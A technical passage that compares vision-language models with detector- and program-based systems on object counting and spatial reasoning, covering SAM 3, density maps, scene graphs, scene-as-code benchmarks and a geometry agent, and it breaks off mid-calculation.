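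Marsili and colleagues gave the true CLEVR table only to the program systems, while GPT-4o and Claude worked from the images. VADAR's lead of about 24 points over both models in this test therefore combines the benefits of a perfect table and of running code, and the experiment cannot separate the two. A more direct test would give a VLM the same table as text and compare its direct answers with those of a program running on that table.

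## Counting with a segmentation model

To answer a plain question such as "How many mugs are there?", a program only has to count the objects a detector finds, so its accuracy depends almost entirely on the detector. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, is a strong candidate for this job. It takes an image and a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and returns a mask for every object that matches. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe training it on 52 million masks covering 4 million different phrases and using it to count.

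### From a noun phrase to a number

SAM 3 turns the picture into vectors and combines them with the vectors for the phrase. A decoder then fills a fixed set of slots, each of which can describe one object. For every slot, it computes a box, a mask and a score between 0 and 1 for how well the object matches the phrase. Code keeps the masks that score above 0.5 and counts them. One pass can't return more masks than there are slots, however many objects the picture contains.

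Any threshold trades missed objects against false ones. Suppose two mugs on the desk score 0.95 and 0.91, the mug half hidden by the laptop scores 0.42, and a pen holder scores 0.38. A threshold of 0.5 gives a count of two, 0.4 gives the correct count of three, and 0.3 gives four because it includes the pen holder.

SAM 3 also tends to return a mask for a whole group as well as one for each object in it, so three mugs standing together can produce four masks. The usual check for duplicates divides the area that two masks share by the area they cover together. If each mug covers 8,000 pixels and the group mask covers 24,000, the result is 8,000/24,000, or 0.33, which is too low to count as a duplicate. Carion and colleagues therefore divide by the area of the smaller mask instead:

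IoM(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|).

For a mug and its group this gives 8,000/8,000, or 1. When the value for two masks exceeds 0.5, the code deletes the one with the lower score. On an internal version of SAM 3, this step, a few lines of ordinary code, raised exact match from 84.8% to 94.0% on one counting test, CountBench, and from 76.9% to 86.3% on another, PixMo-Count. But if the group mask has the highest score of the four, the code deletes the three mug masks and returns a count of one instead of three.

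For counting, Carion and colleagues also switched off the part of SAM 3 that estimates whether the phrase describes anything in the picture. The model normally multiplies each object's score by this estimate, which lowered the internal version's CountBench accuracy from 94.0% to 89.3%. One possible reason is that the multiplication can push an object's score below the threshold, as when an estimate of 0.6 reduces a score of 0.8 to 0.48. Every image in both tests contains at least two of the objects to be counted, so the tests can't show whether switching off the estimate makes the model count objects when there are none.

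### Two tests that stop at ten objects

CountBench contains 540 web images, 60 for each number from 2 to 10. *PaliGemma* (2024) reports that each image came with a caption stating how many objects it shows. PaliGemma's developers wrote the questions that VLMs now answer on this test. PixMo-Count's test set also has 540 images with 2 to 10 objects. Carion and colleagues used 487 images from CountBench and 529 from PixMo-Count because some links no longer worked. The table shows exact match in per cent and mean absolute error (MAE). DINO-X is another open-vocabulary detector, and the other three competitors are VLMs.

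| Model | CountBench: exact match | CountBench: MAE | PixMo-Count: exact match | PixMo-Count: MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 93.8 | 0.12 | 86.2 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4 | 0.24 | 78.2 | 0.38 |
| Molmo-72B | 92.4 | 0.27 | 88.8 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 86.7 | 0.28 | 63.7 | 0.61 |
| DINO-X | 82.9 | 0.62 | 85.0 | 0.21 |

SAM 3's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is about seven images on CountBench, which could be chance, and about 42 images on PixMo-Count. Molmo-72B scored higher than SAM 3 on PixMo-Count, but its developers built the PixMo datasets to train the Molmo models, as *Molmo and PixMo* (2024) describes. In *SITUATE* (2026), training on PixMo-Count raised a Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on the test images from 51.8% to 62.7%. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) also repeats a warning from PixMo's developers that the training and test images may overlap. SAM 3's training data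 consists of images with masks, which PixMo-Count doesn't provide, so SAM 3 probably did not have the advantage of training on it.

PixMo-Count may also favour detectors because of how it was labelled. Alghisi and colleagues explain that standard object detectors produced the labels and people then checked the test images by hand. If images that confused the detectors dropped out, the remaining ones are easier than average for a detector. SAM 3 also had some help on CountBench, where Carion and colleagues gave the VLMs full questions but rewrote them as noun phrases for SAM 3.

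Some newer VLMs have narrowed the gap, and others have closed it. Qwen3.5-27B scores 97.8% on CountBench, according to the leaderboard site LLM Stats, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.2% on the part of PixMo-Count that Jia and colleagues used. But in *Visual Thinking*, Kielar and Chaudhari (2026) ran SAM 3 and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same PixMo-Count images, and SAM 3 still led by 87.2% to 83.4%. A high CountBench score is also a poor guide to performance on harder counting tasks. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-27B got all the colour counts right for only 3% of BedBench's 3D objects.

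### How small errors add up

If a detector finds each object with probability r, independently of the others, and makes no false detections, it finds all N objects with probability

P(exact count) = rᴺ.

With r = 0.99, the count is exactly right 90% of the time for 10 objects (0.99¹⁰ = 0.904) but only 61% for 50 (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605), even though the average error at 50 objects is just half an object. To be exactly right 90% of the time with 50 objects, the detector would have to find 99.8% of them, missing about one in 475.

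The same formula can roughly estimate SAM 3's accuracy on larger counts from its PixMo-Count score. If missed objects caused all its errors, an exact match of 86% on images with 2 to 10 objects would mean it finds about 97.5% of the objects. At that rate, it would count 50 objects correctly 28% of the time.

However, real misses are not independent. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) used SAM 3 to count objects arranged in clean artificial grids. For object types chosen because SAM 3 could recognise them, its count was exactly right on 90% of grids with 12 objects, 83% with 20 and 83% with 30. The formula with r = 0.99 predicts 89%, 82% and 74%. On a second set of recognisable types, accuracy fell only from 83% with 12 objects to 81% with 30. Two older open-vocabulary detectors deteriorated much faster on the first set, with Grounding DINO falling from 85% to 40% and OWLv2 from 69% to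 40%.

When the researchers did not select the object types in advance, SAM 3 returned zero for 16% to 23% of the grids, and these failures were concentrated in a few types. Independent misses would almost never remove all 12 objects from a grid. The model had instead failed to match the phrase to the object, so it missed every copy. An average detection rate does not distinguish between missing a few objects in many grids and missing every object of a few types. Someone who needs to count one kind of part therefore learns more from trying SAM 3 on a few pictures of that part than from its benchmark score.

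### Crowds and density maps

Kielar and Chaudhari also compared SAM 3 with Claude on images with many more objects. They let Claude zoom, crop and divide the image into tiles, but did not let it use a detector. They also tested their own system, Visual Thinking, in which a small VLM suggests alternative phrases and SAM 3 searches again. The table shows the mean absolute error in objects per image and the time Claude took.

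| Test | SAM 3 | SAM 3 on fixed tiles | Visual Thinking | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude: seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixMo-Count (2–10 objects) | 0.23 | – | 0.15 | 0.30 | 16 |
| Fruit of several kinds | 0.34 | – | 0.33 | 0.02 | 16 |
| Parked cars from the air (2–188) | 9.50 | 1.58 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 162 |
| Green citrus fruit among leaves | 26.26 | 24.00 | 14.14 | 16.20 | 64 |
| FSC-147 (7–3,731) | 33.47 | – | 14.78 | 10.50 | 54 |

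Cutting each aerial photograph into four tiles and running SAM 3 on each tile reduced the model's error from 9.5 cars to 1.6. Each car takes up more of a tile than of the full photograph, and each tile contains fewer cars to find. Tiling hardly helped with green fruit on green leaves, because even people find it difficult to tell the fruit from the leaves.

For dense crowds there is an older alternative that does not separate the objects at all. A density estimator is a neural network that assigns each point in the image a small number. During training, people mark each object with one dot, and the correct map spreads each dot into a blur whose values add up to 1. The count is the sum over the whole map:

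count = Σₓ Σᵧ D(x, y).

Where three heads overlap, the map's values may add up to 2.9 without showing where one head ends and the next begins. Marking people with dots also takes much less work than outlining them, which is impractical for thousands of people.

In Kielar and Chaudhari's comparison, T2ICount, a recent density method, had an average error of 11.8 on FSC-147, about a third of SAM 3's, but it had been trained on that dataset and SAM 3 had not. On the parked cars, which T2ICount had not been trained on, its error was 8.6, compared with 1.6 for SAM 3 with tiles. So density estimation does well in crowds that resemble its training data, while a segmenter does better where individual objects are large enough to separate.

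A density map doesn't contain individual objects. A program can add up the left half of the map, but it can't select the red cars, compare two people's positions or give each object a row in a table. Researchers can't check detections one by one either, and *Object Counting Across Modalities* lists localisation accuracy as not applicable to such methods. An overcount in one corner can cancel an undercount in another, with no sign of either error in the total.

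Density counters also have a limited range. The one in *LGCount* (2026) is deterministic, but it is reliable only up to a certain number of objects per pass because it divides every image into the same number of tokens. Splitting the image into tiles brings the number of objects per pass back into range, but the counter can't determine when to tile because its count is unreliable when there are too many objects.

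Claude used a similar shortcut on FSC-147, often counting the objects in a few patches and extrapolating to the rest of the picture. These estimates were off by 10.5 objects on average. When Kielar and Chaudhari counted only the boxes Claude had returned, the error was 30.1, not much better than SAM 3's. Most of the objects in Claude's estimates had no box that anyone could check.

### Giving the detections to a VLM

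A detector's output can also go into a VLM's prompt, so that the model has both the picture and a list of objects. *GroundCount* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) does this with YOLOv13x, a fast detector. Code turns each detection that scores at least 0.5 into a line of text with the object's class, a running number, its position in a three-by-three grid and its score, such as "bowl 2 middle-left: 0.82". The VLM receives these lines after the question.

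They tested five small VLMs with one to four billion parameters on yes-or-no questions such as "Are there 2 bowls in the image?" The table shows the percentage of correct answers, which would be about 50% for guessing.

| Model | Image only | Image and detections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 67.4 | 74.9 | +7.5 |
| Ovis2.5-2B | 74.7 | 81.3 | +6.6 |
| R-4B | 73.7 | 79.9 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 69.4 | 75.6 | +6.2 |
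| InternVL3.5-1B | 64.0 | 62.5 | −1.5 |

The detector alone scored 72.8%. Four of the VLMs scored higher with its list than they or the detector scored alone, so they were not simply copying its count. In the question about bowls, one bowl partly covers the other. Without the list, Qwen3-VL-2B checked the picture repeatedly and never reached an answer, but with both bowls listed it found the second one and answered yes. The list also shortened some models' reasoning. Ovis2.5-2B, for example, took 7.8 seconds per question instead of 10.0.

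InternVL3.5-1B, the smallest model, lost accuracy with the full list. When the list left out scores (67.3%) or positions (66.9%), it did better than with the image alone, so the extra details seem to have confused it. Scores were of little use to the other models too, and removing them improved four of the five models. Positions helped the two models that benefited most from the list and hurt the other three.

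Lowering the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced accuracy the most, adding more false detections to the prompt. Accuracy fell by between 1.3 and 16.9 points compared with the standard list. Molmo2-4B dropped to 58.0%, well below its score without any list, and Ovis2.5-2B dropped to 66.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that avoiding false detections matters more here than finding every object. The models evidently did not use the picture to reject the false entries, even though each had a low score.

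The researchers also tried merging the detector's internal features with those of Ovis2.5-2B instead of using text. The best version reached 78.0% after additional training, less than the 81.3% reached with the plain list and no additional training. All these results come from small models and yes-or-no questions. A model can answer "no" to "Are there 2 bowls?" without distinguishing three bowls from four, so the gains may not carry over to questions that ask for a number.

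### A pattern behind a box

Some counting questions include objects that are not visible. *CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) uses 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, such as cups in rows, with a black box covering part of each pattern. The task is to count all the objects, assuming the pattern continues behind the box. The photographs contain 61 objects on average, of which the box hides 14. Three students tried 100 of the photographs, and their counts were only slightly off.

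The benchmark measures error relative to the size of the count. With true counts y and answers p, the score is

error = 100 · (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − pᵢ| / (|yᵢ| + |pᵢ|).

A perfect tally of the visible objects still has an error of h/(2N − h), where N is the total and h is the number hidden. If the box hides 4 of 16 cups, the tally is 12 and the error is 4/28, or 14%. Better detection can't reduce this error if the detector marks only visible cups, because the tally already includes all of them.

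People had an error of 3.8% on the covered photographs. GPT-4o, the best of six VLMs, had an error of 14.8%. The researchers also tested CountGD, a specialised counting model trained on FSC-147, on the 149 photographs that came from that dataset's test set. Its error was 3.2% on the original photographs and 10.3% on the covered versions. CountGD counts only the visible objects, but it was more accurate than every VLM. Giving its count to the VLMs made them more accurate, but they were still less accurate than CountGD alone, so their guesses about the hidden part added more error than they removed.

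Further tests separated seeing the objects from completing the pattern. When the prompt included the coordinates of all visible objects, GPT-4o's error fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. When it also included the coordinates of the hidden objects, so that the models only had to count a written list, the error fell to 2.9%. Qwen2-VL's error fell from 29.3% to 17.7% and then to 9.6%. These VLMs are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

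A program could complete the pattern too, if someone gives it a rule. One of the photographs shows cans, six of which are visible at these coordinates:

(59, 43), (219, 38), (356, 43), (522, 36), (63, 180), (73, 335).

Grouping similar values gives four columns, near 60, 219, 356 and 522, and three rows, near 40, 180 and 335. Multiplying columns by rows gives 12, the correct total, whereas a tally of the visible cans gives 6. The rule works here because the cans form a complete rectangle and the box leaves one full row and one full column visible. It would fail for cans arranged in a circle or a triangle. Pothiraj and colleagues did not test such a program.

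Hidden objects in a disordered pile require a different calculation. *Automated Counting of Stacked Objects in Industrial Inspection* (2026) uses several photographs to estimate the volume V of a stack and the fraction f of it that the objects fill. With v as the volume of one object, the count is

count = f · V / v.

This did better than counting masks or summing a density map, since both depend on what is visible. People did poorly on the same task. Most counted the objects along each side of the stack and multiplied.

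### Unusual phrases, speed and evidence

SAM 3 accepts any simple noun phrase, but it recognises some better than others. Carion and colleagues tested it on 100 specialised detection datasets, using each dataset's labels as the phrases. Its average precision, which combines how many objects a model finds with how accurately it marks them, was 15 out of 100 overall and 2.6 on medical images. After training on each dataset, it averaged 62. In Kielar and Chaudhari's fruit test, SAM 3 did not recognise "sweet apple" and often marked the red apples next to the sweet ones. Claude, which could interpret the phrase, made almost no errors.

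Rephrasing can recover some of these objects. SAM 3 found nothing in a picture of sweets when the phrase was "finger food", but when Visual Thinking's VLM suggested "corn candy" and "triangular candy", SAM 3 found every piece. Broad phrases can add the wrong objects. For example, "green fruit" may find missed limes but also green apples. The system therefore gives broad phrases less weight and counts an object only if SAM 3 also detects it confidently with a narrow phrase. Even so, in one picture of vases, the suggestion "jar" added a small jar to the count.

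SAM 3 also does not handle long descriptions such as "the mugs that someone has already used". For these, Carion and colleagues had a VLM choose the phrases to give SAM 3 and select among the masks it returned. This took up to 60 steps on difficult requests. In one case, the VLM correctly turned a description into "black umbrella" but then selected the wrong mask.

SAM 3 is much faster than Claude. It takes 0.03 seconds for an image with more than 100 objects on an H200, a data-centre chip, and Kielar and Chaudhari measured 0.16 seconds per pass. Claude took between 16 and 162 seconds per image at extra-high reasoning effort, and would presumably be faster at a lower setting. For 10,000 photographs like those in PixMo-Count, SAM 3 would need about 27 minutes and Claude, processing them one at a time, would need 45 hours. Visual Thinking took 5 seconds per image on PixMo-Count but 51 on FSC-147,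 almost as long as Claude, because it searched many tiles there.

Neither study reports prices. SAM 3 is free to download, so the main expense of running it is graphics card time, whereas Claude's provider charges by the token. A VLM can answer a question about mugs, plates and spoons in a single call, but SAM 3 takes one phrase at a time, so the same question needs three searches and someone has to write code to combine the results.

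Each object in SAM 3's count has a mask and a score. A user can display the masks over the photograph, delete a false one, or have a person check only those with scores near 0.5. Claude also returns boxes, but in crowded pictures its count often includes objects it didn't box. Masks make false detections easier to find than missed objects, which have no mask and could be anywhere else in the picture.

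## Writing the scene down before answering

A VLM can also write its own scene representation before it answers, without a separate detector. This could help because models sometimes use written facts better than facts in an image. For example, BedBench's fine-tuned model named the most common colours almost perfectly when it had its own correct counts as text. *Caption This, Reason That* (2025) reports that models often solve visual tasks better from their own captions than from the image.

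But the model has to write an accurate description and then answer in line with it. *Sophon* (2026) finds that open models often describe a picture wrongly, and that in about 25–30% of cases the description is right but the final answer contradicts it.

### Rebuilding a scene as code

In *3D Primitives are a Spatial Language for VLMs*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether models benefit from describing a scene in code. The researchers work at Unity, which makes software for building video games. Their benchmark, SpatialBabel, has 1,000 computer-drawn scenes. Each scene contains 3 to 20 simple shapes, such as cubes and cones, and no shape is largely hidden.

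A model sees one picture and writes code that rebuilds the scene. It does this in six formats: Three.js (a JavaScript library for 3D graphics), Unity's C#, Python for the 3D programs Blender and Open3D, JSON (structured text), and Scene Language, a little-used research format. In JSON, a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere could look like this:

```
{"scene_id": "predicted",
 "objects": [
   {"class_name": "cube",   "position": [-1.0, 0.5, 0.4],
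    "rotation": [0, 0, 0],  "scale": [1, 1, 1], "material": "red"},
   {"class_name": "sphere", "position": [1.2, 0.5, -0.8],
    "rotation": [0, 0, 0],  "scale": [1, 1, 1], "material": "blue"}],
 "camera": {"position": [0, 3, 8], "target": [0, 0, 0], "fov": 60.0}}
```

The three position values run from left to right, from bottom to top and from back to front. The cube is therefore to the left of the sphere and in front of it.

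To score the code, a program turns it into a list of objects and pairs them with the true objects so that the distances between them are as small as possible. The score is the average of five parts, each between 0 and 1:

score = (parse rate + F1 + class accuracy + position fidelity + scale fidelity) / 5.

The parse rate is the share of outputs from which the program can read a scene. F1 falls when the model omits or invents objects. Class accuracy is the share of paired objects with the right shape. Position fidelity is 1 minus the typical error in position, measured as a fraction of the scene's extent. Size fidelity is 1 minus the typical error in size.

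If the true scene also contained a green cone, the code above would list two of the three objects and no extra ones, for an F1 of 0.8. If both shapes were correct, with a position error of a tenth of the scene's extent and a size error of 0.2, the five parts of the score would be 1, 0.8, 1, 0.9 and 0.8, giving a score of 0.90.

The same model can score much higher in one format than in another. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.83 in Three.js and 0.58 in Scene Language, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B ranged from 0.67 in Blender Python to 0.32 in Scene Language. A poor reconstruction can therefore reflect trouble with the format as well as trouble seeing the scene.

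### Answering from the model's own code

Liu and colleagues then asked 13 models 800 questions about 100 of the scenes. In Code-CoT (code chain-of-thought), they prompt the model to write a complete reconstruction of the scene in code and then use it to answer. For comparison, they also prompt the model to reason step by step in ordinary prose about the objects' shapes, colours and approximate 3D positions, so it still writes the scene down before answering.

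The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight of the models. Each model had rebuilt scenes in four formats. "Best format" is the one in which its rebuilt scenes were most accurate, and "worst format" is the one in which they were least accurate.

| Model | Direct | Written reasoning | Code, best format | Code, worst format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 51.4 |
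| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.1 | 42.6 | 46.9 | 46.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 47.6 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 45.6 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2 | 47.4 | 46.4 | 43.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 40.0 | 37.1 | 42.6 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.1 | 38.6 | 37.5 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36.4 | 41.8 | 18.8 | 32.8 |

When each model used its best format, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most from code (6.4 points), but it did slightly better with written reasoning. The strongest models barely changed. Most of them generate hidden reasoning tokens even when they answer "directly", so those tokens may already include a description of the scene. With 800 questions, each score has a margin of error of about ±3.5 points, so many of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

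Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 17.6 points when it wrote the scene in Blender Python. Its output often ran on without ending, so it probably never answered many of the questions. With Three.js it scored 37.2%, about the same as when it answered directly. The loss is therefore weak evidence about scene representations in general.

Accurate reconstruction does not seem to be what helped. The 12 models other than Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 45.4% on answers with the format that gave their most accurate reconstructions and 45.3% with the format that gave their least accurate ones.

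### Relation scores that hardly differ

How well a model reconstructed scenes also did not predict how accurately it answered direct questions about relations, such as which object is to the left of another. Among nine models, reconstruction F1 ranged from 0.44 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.94 for Claude Opus 4.7, but all nine scored between 35.7% and 38.2% on relations. The correlation was 0.12. Liu and colleagues conclude that models have spatial knowledge they don't use when they answer in words.

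The questions or their scoring may better explain the narrow range of scores. The published percentages fit a set of 314 relation questions, of which eight of the nine models each answered between 117 and 120 correctly. Models of such different ability are very unlikely to have almost the same skill at these questions. The scoring program checks each answer for an exact phrase, so if that phrase is "left of", the reply "on the left" gets no credit. The range is probably narrow because only some of the questions have answers that models naturally word in the required way.

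Two other categories have similar problems. About 148 of the 800 questions ask for an object's exact coordinates, and every model scores close to zero on them. A model that answered everything else correctly would therefore score only about 82% overall. On questions that compare objects, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 3.5% when it answered directly and 36.5% when it reasoned in writing first. Changes in how it worded its answers may explain as much of this increase as better reasoning does.

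Multiple-choice questions about photographs avoid most of these problems. On the 3D half of CV-Bench, writing code raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 from 84.0% to 89.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 80.4% to 86.3% and GPT-5 from 83.8% to 87.0%. Reasoning in prose did about as well, at 87.8%, 87.8% and 89.6% respectively. Opus was the only one of eight commercial models for which the best code format beat prose. Two small models lost about 10 points with code, including Qwen3-VL-8B, which fell from 92.9% to 83.2%. Describing the scene, in code or in prose, can therefore help strong models with depth and distance.

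### Running the questions on the parsed scene

In Code-CoT, the model reads its own code and generates the answer. A program could instead answer the questions from the parsed scene. Liu and colleagues built most of what this requires. Their software turns a model's Three.js code into a table of objects, and fixed rules derive questions and answers from that table. But they used these answers only to train the models further, and they report no score for a program answering the test questions. Their results therefore lack the most direct comparison between a VLM and a program that use the same scene representation.

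The program would not necessarily have done better. Averaged over the six formats, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.76 but a class accuracy of only 0.38 and a position fidelity of 0.57. Its code often had about the right number of objects, so the program might have counted well, but it would often have compared the wrong shapes or positions. In photorealistic indoor scenes, two Qwen models listed about 10 objects on average, whereas the typical scene contained 26, so a program would have undercounted badly.

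The training did raise Qwen3-VL-8B's direct score on SpatialBabel from 39.1% to 47.1%. Most of the gain was on comparisons, where the model had now practised the expected kind of answer. Liu and colleagues report that its accuracy on the 2D half of CV-Bench rose from 70.3% to 80.0%. However, the untrained model had already scored 80.4% on that half in their comparison of prompts, so this gain may partly come from how they asked the questions or read the answers.

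*SpaceMCP* (Izhac, Yoshida and Clark, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. Using scenes reconstructed from video, it lets a model call functions that compute answers from a scene graph, a record of objects and how they relate. Giving the model the same facts as plain text brought only part of the benefit.

### Supplying a perfect description

If a model's own description contains errors, a perfect one should help more. Gardea, Ji and Yen tested this in *What VLMs Need to See*, using about 2,000 computer-drawn scenes of three to six shapes. They put 19,024 questions to five open models with two to four billion parameters. Each model saw the picture alone, then the same picture with a perfect description listing every object's coordinates and a relation for every pair. Four of the models could also take a second image showing the true depth of every point.

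The depth image lowered the accuracy of all four, by 1.1 to 4.3 points. The description lowered the average accuracy of four of the five models, even though it contained the answer to most of the questions. Qwen3-VL-4B, the best of them, shows where it helped and where it hurt (in per cent):

| Question | Picture only | Picture and description |
|---|---|---|
| Which object is closest to or farthest from the camera? | 65.3 | 86.9 |
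| Does a given relation hold between two objects? | 86.6 | 78.4 |
| How many objects of a kind are there? | 77.1 | 60.2 |
| Is one object closer than another? | 75.4 | 57.0 |

Gemma 3 was the exception. Its score rose 13.1 points from a very low 36.1%. With the picture alone, it had answered "yes" to 99% of the relation questions, and adding the description partly corrected this bias.

Gardea and colleagues argue that small models have the spatial information but lack the ability to use it. The study's instructions probably made the problem worse, since models had to reply with one word, a number or a short phrase and so could not copy out the relevant lines of the description before answering. A program given the same description would only have needed to look up the relation or count the entries.

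Including the picture may lower a model's accuracy. Ji, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave a model the true object data for scenes from a version of CLEVR. It scored 47.1% with the picture alone, 48.8% with the picture and the data, and 52.3% with the data alone. Even without a picture to misread, the model got only about half of the questions right, although programs can answer CLEVR questions almost perfectly from such data.

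However, a model can learn to use a written scene graph. In *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about a robot's route through a simulated house. The model saw a blank image, so it could learn about the route only from the scene graph. It scored 64.8% with the questions alone and 75.9% when it also had the graph as text.

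The researchers also supplied the graph as vectors alongside the text. To test whether the model used them, they replaced the vectors with those of a different route. Only 12 of 800 answers changed, about as many as when they reran the test unchanged. Replacing the text lowered accuracy by 16.4 points. The model therefore relied on the text and did not use the vectors, which measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed.

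How much extra information helps also depends on its relevance to the question. *When More Is Less* (2026) compared different kinds and amounts of added spatial information across three model families and found that adding more did not reliably improve the answers.

### Prompting for a scene graph

Ji and colleagues also had models write scene graphs themselves. They first prompted the model to list, in JSON, the objects, attributes and relations relevant to the question. In a second prompt, they gave it the picture and its own graph and asked for the answer. Asking for the graph and the answer in a single prompt worked less well, apparently because models went straight to the answer.

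On CV-Bench, the two prompts raised Llama 4 Scout from 53.8% to 75.7% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 60.5% to 68.1%. These gains are much larger than on SpatialBabel, but the starting scores are suspiciously low. Llama 4 Scout scored 31.3% on distance questions, where guessing between the two options would give 50%. The second prompt also specifies an answer format, which may have allowed the scoring program to read answers it could not read before. Liu and colleagues measured over 70% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's direct answers on each half of CV-Bench, more than the model scored in this study with a scene graph.

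A graph also lowers accuracy if the model writes it badly. PaliGemma 2, a small model, scored 66.8% after training on spatial questions, but only 57.1% when it wrote a graph first. Its counting accuracy fell from 65.1% to 40.1%.

Asking for more structure did not help either. When Llama 4 Scout also had to reason through its graph with program-like operations, its score fell from 75.7% to 51.6%, lower than when it answered directly. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop to faulty code or logic. The model had to generate the operations as well as the graph, and computation helps only if the operations are correct.

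### Maps of several rooms

No single picture shows a whole apartment, so an agent moving through one has to combine what it sees into a map. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated homes with three rooms and 12 objects. After exploring, the agent answers questions such as where one object is relative to another, or what it would see from a given position.

GPT-5.2 averaged 46.0% on these questions and Gemini 3 Pro 57.3%, compared with 96.4% for people. When given the true map, both models reached about 95%. They did slightly worse when they had to write down their own map first than when they answered directly.

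These models can reason from a correct map, unlike the small models in the test of perfect descriptions, but the maps they made themselves were poor. GPT-5.2 scored 72% on the positions of objects it had just seen but 42% on positions in its final map, partly because it overwrote correct entries as it explored. It scored only 20% on recording which way objects faced.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models encode more information about the rooms than their maps contain. Writing a wrong map may also lead a model to repeat the map's errors in its answer. Their experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

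An external map can prevent some of these errors. *Denser Input, Worse Agent*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a system that uses separate agents to interpret the images and stores the map outside the main model. The paper reports better maps for all three leading models in the study, but task accuracy rose only when the model was capable enough, and otherwise stayed level or fell.

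The study attributes this difference to coverage, the share of objects on the map, which depends on how well the agent explores. If the map shows 8 of 12 objects in exactly the right places, the agent still can't use it to answer a question about the other four. It is plausible that a model needs a certain level of ability to benefit, but three models are too few to establish where that level lies.

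### Floor plans from photographs

The newest models are much better at building some kinds of map. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, an agent gets about 20 photographs of an apartment and must produce a floor plan showing the rooms, their relative sizes and the doorways between them. The agent works through 50 apartments in turn and can keep notes on what it has learned.

The score treats each plan as a graph in which rooms are points and doorways are the lines between them. Half of the score is the Jaccard similarity between the agent's connections A and the true connections B:

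J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If an apartment has five connections and the agent draws five, of which four are correct, the two plans contain six different connections, so J is 4/6, or 0.67. Another 20% of the score depends on how many doorways each room has, 10% on how densely the rooms are connected, 10% on the number of rooms, 5% on the number of doors and 5% on orientation. Rotating or mirroring the whole plan doesn't change the score.

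A random plan also gets some of this right, so Andon Labs rescales the result. If s is the plan's score and r the score of the random baseline, the final score is

(s − r) / (1 − r),

which is 0 for the baseline and 1 for a perfect plan. With a random baseline of 0.30, for example, a plan that scores 0.70 would get 0.57.

Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as people. Gemini 4 Argon follows with 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 with 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra with 0.497. GPT-5.5, one of the leading models when the benchmark came out, scores 0.362. A VLM can therefore build a useful representation of a home from ordinary photographs, and the best models have improved quickly.

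The match with people is approximate because the human score comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments. The score also depends more on how rooms connect than on their geometry, so a plan with every doorway in place but a bedroom drawn at twice its proper size could still score close to 1. That plan would be good enough to count the rooms between the kitchen and the bathroom, but not to compute whether a sofa fits along the bedroom wall.

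## Computing distances and viewpoints with geometry code

Code can work out whether a dining table is to the left of someone sitting on a sofa, but it needs the positions of the sofa and the table and the direction the sofa faces, which a floor plan showing only which rooms connect does not include. *Geometrically Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning*, presented at the vision conference CVPR in 2026, describes GCA, an agent that combines a VLM with vision tools to estimate these positions and the direction from ordinary photographs. Systems such as VADAR also write code that calls vision tools, but GCA's VLM must first write down whose viewpoint applies and what it has to measure.

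### Sitting on the sofa

One of the paper's examples comes with two photographs of an apartment. The question is where the well-lit area in the first photograph is for someone sitting on the sofa. The options are front right, back right, front left and back left. GCA answers it in seven steps:

1. The VLM states the frame of reference. The viewpoint follows the sofa, so "front" means the direction in which the sofa faces.
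2. The VLM states the objective, which is the position of the well-lit area relative to the sofa. It identifies this area as the kitchen island.
3. A reconstruction tool estimates where each camera stood and places the visible surfaces in one shared 3D coordinate system.
4. A detector draws boxes around the sofa and the possible islands, and the VLM picks the right box.
5. A segmenter turns each box into a mask, and code collects the 3D points that belong to the masked pixels. Their average is the object's position.
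6. Another model estimates which way the sofa faces.
7. The VLM writes Python code that combines these values. The code returns "front right".

In step 2 of the published example, the written objective mistakenly refers to a round dining table, probably left over from another version of the question, but the code correctly measures the kitchen island.

For step 3, GCA uses VGGT, a neural network that estimates 3D points and camera positions in a single pass. Older methods match details across photographs, refine the result in several stages, and often need controlled shooting conditions, as *SpaceMind* (2025) explains.

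Step 1 relies on everyday knowledge, which VLMs have. Someone sitting on a sofa faces the same way as the sofa, but someone washing their hands faces the sink, so their front points the opposite way from the sink's. GCA can also take the frame of reference from a camera, or from a line between two objects if the question gives their relative direction, such as the oven being north of the sink.

### The calculation with numbers

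In an invented room seen from above, the camera is at (0, 0). The first coordinate is metres to the camera's right, and the second is metres in front of it. A sofa is at s = (2, 5) and a table is at p = (1, 3). The sofa faces partly towards the camera, in the direction f = (0.6, −0.8). Turning f clockwise by 90° gives r = (−0.8, −0.6), the direction to the right of someone sitting on the sofa.

The code first subtracts the viewer's position from the table's:

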